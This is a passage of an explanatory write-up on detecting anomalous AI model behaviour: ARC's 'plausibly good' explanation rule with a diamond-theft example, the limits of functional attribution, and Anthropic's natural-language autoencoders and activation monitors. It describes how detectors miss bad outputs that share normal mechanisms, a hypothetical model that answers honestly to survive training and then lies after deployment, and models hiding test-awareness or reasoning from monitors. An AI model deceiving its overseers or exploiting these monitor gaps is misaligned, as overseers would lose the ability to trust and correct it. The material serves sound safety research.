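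ARC's proposed rule depends heavily on the trusted data. The developer chooses ε, an upper limit on the share of trusted cases that have a bad explanation. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in 99% of trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 0.95% because a lock stopped a robber, and in 0.05% because of unnoticed tampering. If ε is 0.1%, every plausibly good set has to include the lock, but one of them leaves out tampering. The detector therefore accepts cases where the lock stopped a robber and flags tampering, as it should. If ε is 2%, the set containing only "nobody tried" is plausibly good, so the detector flags both the lock cases and tampering.

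A second sensor might help. Suppose the diamond also rests on a plate that registers its weight. When a lock stops the robber, the camera image and the weight reading still share their usual cause, the diamond's presence. To hide a theft, a robber has to fake each reading separately. ARC suggests accepting new reasons for normal readings as long as they act through the usual common cause, but had mostly set this idea aside until it had a workable definition of explanation.

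The detectors also pick up harmless differences. Mistral never properly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, but the detectors still separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts with an average AUROC of 0.88. They were detecting an internal difference that had little effect on the answers. Functional attribution flags images that are merely unfamiliar. In a standard test with a CIFAR-10 classifier, it distinguished normal photos from very different image collections with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94.

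### The same mechanism for good and bad ends

The opposite error occurs when the usual process produces a bad output. A model that predicts video by simulating light would apply the same laws of optics to a real diamond and a fake one. Only the simulated objects would differ, and they also differ between harmless videos. A detector would have to respond to the diamond being fake while ignoring harmless differences, such as the color of the robber's coat.

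Functional attribution could miss an output produced for a bad reason if most of the mechanism behind it also produces normal outputs. Suppose two independent changes to the weights, a and b, have equal variance. If a trusted example's loss moves with a and a new example's loss moves with b, the correlation between the losses is 0. If the new example's loss moves with 3a + b instead, the correlation is 0.95, and the example could easily pass as normal. The argument that backdoors rely on rarely used weights doesn't apply here, because it depends on the bad mechanism being largely separate from the one behind normal performance.

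A model's lies may come from a different mechanism than its trusted answers, or from the same one. ARC imagines a model that predicts honestly during training because it expects this to help it survive, then lies after deployment. ARC hopes to distinguish the honest answers from the lies because honest answers vary with what the model believes, while lies vary with its strategy. But if the model has always calculated which answer will best satisfy the museum, the same calculation produced both the trusted answers and the lie, so a detector that compares mechanisms may not flag the lie.

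### Translating activations into words

A detector that could describe a model's reason in words would let a person judge whether the reason was harmful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic worked toward this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

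Anthropic wants such tools partly because reading what a model writes is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.
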